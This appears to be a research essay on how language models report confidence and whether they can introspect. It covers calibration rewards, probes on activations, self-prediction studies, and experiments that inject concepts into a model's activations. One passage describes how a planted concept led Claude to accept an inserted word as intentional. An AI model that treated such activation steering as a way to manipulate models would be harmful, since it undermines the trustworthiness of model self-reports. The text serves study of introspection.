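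In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues correct this by subtracting a Brier penalty from the reward. Let *z* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *c* be the stated confidence. The reward is

*z* − (*c* − *z*)²

A model with a probability *p* of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating *p*, and that reward is *p*². If it has an 80% chance of being right, it can expect 0.64 by reporting 80% but only 0.60 by reporting 100%. The reward for the right answer, *z*, is essential because with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and reporting 0% confidence. With both the reward and the penalty, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting the true probability that it is right.

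Damani and colleagues found that ordinary training on right answers made calibration worse, while their method improved it without reducing accuracy. The improvement extended to kinds of tasks the models had not trained on.

Mark Steyvers, Catarina Belém and Padhraic Smyth found a limit to such transfer in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025). They trained models on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia, and the models' confidence also became more accurate on medical and legal questions. But training models to rate their confidence in single answers did not improve their judgments of which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly, or vice versa. The training seems to have carried over more easily to new subjects than to new forms of judgment, though training on both tasks gave broader gains.

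Some training instead aims to make a model's words match its own uncertainty, whether or not that uncertainty reflects how often the model is right. Liu and colleagues report that rewarding models for judging their own accuracy consistently improved this match. The two aims conflict, for example, when a model gives a 90% probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time, because "90%" is the faithful report but "60%" is more useful.

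One can also correct a model's confidence without changing the model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes a correction based on one set of trivia questions and applied unchanged to another, and states that it comes with no guarantee once the questions change. Kamath and colleagues found earlier that such corrections worked better when based partly on examples from outside the original subject.

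Whether verbal confidence is as well calibrated as token probability can depend on the language. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), seven models answered multiple-choice questions in English and in several African languages. In English, the two measures were about equally well calibrated. In the African languages, verbal confidence had a calibration error of 0.56, compared with 0.43 for token probability, and was the worse measure for six of the seven models. Checking calibration only in English would have missed this difference, although token probability was better at ranking answers there too.

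## Whether a language model needs access to its own states to know when it is right

Gemma's confidence ratings come from a signal inside the model, but so does everything else it writes, so this alone doesn't show that Gemma has privileged access to its own chances of being right. It has such access if the signal reflects something private, such as whether its memory holds the answer. If the signal instead reflects something anyone could see, such as how obscure the question is, Gemma is judging itself much as an outsider would. Either kind of signal could produce useful ratings. To find out which one is at work, researchers have first had to decide what would count as introspection in a machine.

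### Three definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025) give the least demanding definition of introspection in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They count a model's report about itself as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. To show what fails this test, they asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini replied that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. They think it was imitating how human writers talk about their work.

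Their successful example concerns temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. A low temperature had made Gemini's recent answers consistent and unsurprising, and Gemini correctly estimated from those answers that the setting was low.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. If she reads it and says she has a fever, her report is accurate and the fever helped cause it, but she hasn't introspected. They therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Gemini's estimate of its sampling temperature fails this test, since anyone can guess the temperature from its answers.

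They also found that such estimates are easily skewed. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at a range of temperatures. Each model then judged whether its own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. They judged their own temperature no better than another model that saw the same prompt and sentence, and neither did better than guessing.

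In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) agree that introspection requires privileged access, but they also require the model's report to come from a representation *of* another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". They add this condition because a language model uses its internal states for everything it does, including judging whether a film review is positive, which nobody calls introspection.

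A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size might be very reliable without representing the activations *as* activations. Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for such representations, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. They say the evidence would be stronger if a signal responded to many kinds of abnormal processing, the model used it to hedge its answers, and the signal distinguished tampering from activations that were merely large.

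Someone who only wants to know which answers to trust doesn't need such representations. Song and colleagues' requirement matters more in practice, because if an outsider can judge a model's answers just as well with no more effort, the model's self-assessment adds no information.

### Can a language model introspect at all?

Philosophers disagree about whether current language models can introspect. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that they cannot. One of her three reasons is that introspection takes time, so it needs a subject who lasts from beginning to end. A chatbot, she says, processes each step of a conversation separately, perhaps in different data centres, and only a written record connects the steps. She grants that some people will think a subject that exists only for a moment could still introspect.

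Her next argument doesn't depend on a lasting subject. Someone who feels hungry cannot sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry, but is it me?" Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. A model that judges its sampling temperature from a passage of text lacks this immunity, because another model might have written the passage. Finally, she thinks the lightweight definition would make introspection trivial. It would count a smart heating system as introspecting because the system monitors and adjusts the temperature of every room and sends reports to its owner's phone, although it does not introspect.

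In *Introspective Machines*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) reject five objections to machine introspection, including that training distorts what models report about themselves and that models only mimic language. They also suggest that models' processing power and skill with patterns may give them better theories of mind than people have, and so make them more reliable introspectors.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "introspection". A better theory of mind would help a model draw conclusions about itself from evidence, but Zakharova denies that drawing conclusions from one's past behaviour is introspection. Her arguments also don't settle whether a model's judgments about itself are reliable, since the heating system's readings may be perfectly accurate. Her point about misidentification applies to judgments that a model bases on text. It applies less to a model that responds directly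 to a signal in its own activations, if there is such a signal that other models lack.

### Whose states predict whether an answer is right?

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own activations predict its correctness better than other models' activations do. They recorded activations from three models of similar size, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, at the end of each question, before any answer. They then trained probes to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. Some probes used that model's own activations. Others used another model's activations for the same question, or those of an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for comparing meanings.

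If a model has private information about how likely it is to be right, a probe on its own activations should predict its accuracy better than a probe on another model's. On the full sets of questions, probes on a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. Gemma's activations did predict its factual accuracy slightly better than the other models' activations did. But they also usually predicted Llama's and Qwen's accuracy better than any other outside model's activations did, so Gemma may simply represent questions better.

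Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding private information in their activations. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Suppose a probe on Llama's activations predicts perfectly when Llama will be right, but uses no information about Qwen. If the two models agree on 800 questions out of 1,000, the probe will still predict Qwen's results correctly 80% of the time. Qwen's activations might contain private information about Qwen, but comparing probes on the two models would hardly show it, because Llama's private information predicts Qwen's results nearly as well.

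They therefore tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, since a probe could then have learnt to predict whether the outside model was right and give the opposite answer. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave the best predictions for all three models on all three datasets. In mathematics they still gave no advantage, and on one dataset the outside probes often did better.

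On the disputed factual questions, the model's own probe closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect AUROC. AUROC itself rose by only 0.015 to 0.034 in a version of the analysis that added a larger Qwen model as a rival. The published figures imply that the three models' own probes scored between about 0.50 and 0.57 on these questions, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 on the full factual sets. Correctness on the disputed questions was therefore very hard to predict, even with private information.

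The test also handicaps the outside probes. In the example, the probe that tracks Llama perfectly would be wrong about Qwen on every question where the two models disagree. The factual result is good evidence that each model's activations contain information specific to that model. It doesn't show that this information would help much on an ordinary mix of questions, where the measured benefit was close to zero.

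The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew from about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the models. Ashuach and colleagues think it reflects the retrieval of facts, which one model may have in memory and another may not. The difficulty of a mathematical problem depends more on its structure, which is available to every model. Even for facts, much of the signal was available without access to the model's own states. When they gave a model only the names and nouns from each question, a probe of its activations still achieved between 54% and 75% of the original probe's above-chance performance. The subject of a question is apparently a good clue to whether a model will answer correctly, as familiar words are for people.

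Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it.

### Predicting what one would say

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use information that outsiders lack. They asked a model, for example, what the second letter of its answer would be if it were asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If the model would answer "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". The model had to make its prediction without writing out any reasoning.

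Binder and colleagues tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour. Before training on this task, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common result. After training on examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of task rose from 33% to 49%. The main test was whether another model could learn to predict a model's behaviour equally well from the same examples, and it could not. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, without telling it about the change, its predictions followed its new behaviour.

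They suggest that the model simulates itself: it works out internally what it would answer, then reads off the second letter. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access, but not that the model must represent its own representations to do it. Song and colleagues also treat the result as evidence of privileged access. Yet an outsider who can run Llama can see its answer by asking it to continue the list, which may take no more computation than asking it to predict that answer.

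The ability was also narrow. Models did poorly at predicting properties of long outputs, such as stories, and the training didn't carry over to related tasks involving self-awareness. More importantly for confidence, a model can correctly predict that it will say "Togo" without judging whether that answer is right.

Other apparent successes have turned out to need no privileged access. In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues reported that models could learn to predict labels calculated from their own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict these labels just as well from the model's initial encoding of the words, before any further processing. When Singh's team used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the most common label.

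Li Ji-An's team had also reported that models could control their activations on request, but a model can do that by writing a sentence with the right meaning. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed this option by making models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score, without learning that the score came from their activations. Four open models showed small effects in some settings but no reliable control.

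### Noticing a planted thought

Lindsey tested this more directly by changing a model's activations and asking whether it noticed. To plant the concept of bread, for example, he recorded Claude's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the difference to Claude's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. He counted a trial as a success only if Claude reported the thought *before* mentioning the word and then named the concept correctly. Otherwise, Claude could have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

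Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported injected thoughts about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. None of the publicly released Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". In one failed trial, Claude denied detecting a thought about the ocean but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

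In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation, where it made no sense. When asked about it afterwards, Claude called it an accident. If Lindsey had also planted the concept of bread in Claude's earlier activations, Claude tended to accept the word as intentional. Claude's answer seems to depend on its earlier internal states, and planting a false concept in those states could mislead it about what it had meant to write.

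Singh and colleagues found a gap in the main experiment's design. Every trial was either normal or injected, so "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. They added trials with normal activations but a strange prompt, such as one saying that everything was about sushi. When models had to answer either that there was an injection or that there wasn't, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection in these trials.

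Giving the models a third option, for a manipulated prompt, didn't help them tell manipulated prompts from injections. Llama chose "injection" too often, and Qwen tended to report that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be noticing that something is odd, rather than that someone has altered their activations. They couldn't run the test on the Claude models in Lindsey's study, so those models may be able to tell the difference.

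Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested whether models that detect an injected concept can also identify it. They injected 821 concepts into two very large open models. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of intelligible responses but named the right concept in at most 14%. Llama's figures were 32% and 13%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 75% of the time.

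Two further results suggest that detecting and naming are separate processes:

- **Stopping early.** When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before Qwen began its reply, it detected almost as many injections as before. But with injections in the middle and later layers, it mentioned the planted concept much less often. A continuing injection pushes a model towards talking about the concept, so it can produce the right name without any inner recognition.
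- **Timing.** Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and correct ones later, sometimes after more than 40 words. If Qwen had recognised the concept when it detected the injection, there would have been no reason for the delay.

They compare their models to people like the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, because the models detect something real and then make up the details. Even the detection should be treated with some caution, because at one setting where the effect was strong, Qwen also reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, but it reported injections more often.

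*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that eight smaller open models did no better than chance when asked whether something had changed in their computation. Yet a probe on the same activations could tell altered runs from normal ones with 96% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but was less confident in it after an alteration. Another reported alterations almost perfectly after training on the task. The models therefore contained information about the alterations that their answers did not reflect without training.

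A vague sense that something is wrong could still help a model judge its answers. The pilot who might have hypoxia can stop relying on her fuel calculation without knowing which step was wrong. But such a warning is useful only if it tends to come when answers are wrong. These experiments tested whether models notice tampering, not whether they notice their own ordinary mistakes.

### A program that reads its own credence

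Suppose a program had much better access to its own states than any of these models. It stores a credence, to two decimal places, for every claim it has considered, and uses these numbers in all its decisions. When someone asks how confident it is, it reports the stored number exactly. Suppose also that it can know things.

Suppose the program's credence that a defendant is guilty falls from 0.95 to 0.30 in steps of 0.01. At 0.80 the program is certain that its credence is at least 0.8, and at 0.79 it is certain that it isn't, whereas the juror in the same position could not always tell. Williamson's premise that whoever knows she is in a state will still be in it a moment later may therefore fail for this program, because its certainty that it is in the state ends as abruptly as the state does. Having a credence of at least 0.8 could be luminous for the program, provided that copying errors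 could not easily occur.

Suppose the program has a credence of 0.97, based on yesterday's newspapers, that Lincoln is President. When Lincoln dies, the program is in N.N.'s position. It still reports its confidence correctly but cannot tell that it no longer knows.

Its programmers could add an entry marked "known" and have the program fill it in whenever a credence is above 0.95 and comes from a reliable newspaper. The program could read this entry perfectly too, but the entry would still be wrong about Lincoln. To be right every time, the entry would have to change whenever the relevant facts did, and the program can't ensure that by reading its own memory.

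Whether this program introspects depends on the definition. It easily meets Comșa and Shanahan's. Whether it meets Song and colleagues' depends on who else can read its memory. If the programmers published the stored numbers, an outsider could look them up with equally little computation, and the program would no longer count as introspecting, even though its reports would be the same. Singh and colleagues' definition requires the program to represent the number as its own credence rather than merely copy it. None of these differences affects how often the claims it holds at 0.97 are true.

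Perfect access guarantees the user that any change in the program's credences will show up in its next report. But suppose the newspapers it relies on used to be right 97% of the time, and a censor takes them over, so that they are now right only half the time. If the program has no information about the censor, it will keep forming credences of 0.97 and reporting them exactly, and half of the claims it reports with that confidence will be false.

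The three measures of a real language model's confidence often disagree, so the model has no single stored number to copy.

### Good confidence without looking inward

A hypothetical model detects nothing about how it produces its answers, but it has learnt from the marked tests of similar models that they get 90% of questions right on well-known subjects and 40% on obscure ones. For each question, it checks whether the subject is well known or obscure and states the matching figure as its chance of being right.

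Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions, 700 of them on well-known subjects, with the same accuracy as the other models. It will be right 630 times on the well-known subjects and 120 times on the obscure ones. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its resolution is fairly good, with an AUROC of 0.78. Ashuach and colleagues' outside probes are a more sophisticated version of the same approach. On ordinary questions, they predicted a model's accuracy about as well as the model's own states did.

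This method is unreliable when the model changes but the questions stay the same. Suppose developers shrink the model to run on a phone, and it loses so much knowledge that it gets only 60% of questions on well-known subjects right. The subjects still look familiar, so it still reports 90% confidence. Song and colleagues' models made a similar mistake when they judged temperature by the style of a sentence and ignored the actual setting, which had changed.

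Privileged access could make a practical difference if it let a model detect when its memory had failed to produce an answer, because the model might then lower its confidence without anyone retesting it. Binder and colleagues' models adjusted their predictions when training changed their behaviour, which suggests that something similar is possible, although they were predicting what they would say, not whether it was true. The small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions suggests that models have some private information about their memories. Until there is better evidence that models use this information, developers who alter a model should recheck its confidence on questions with known answers.
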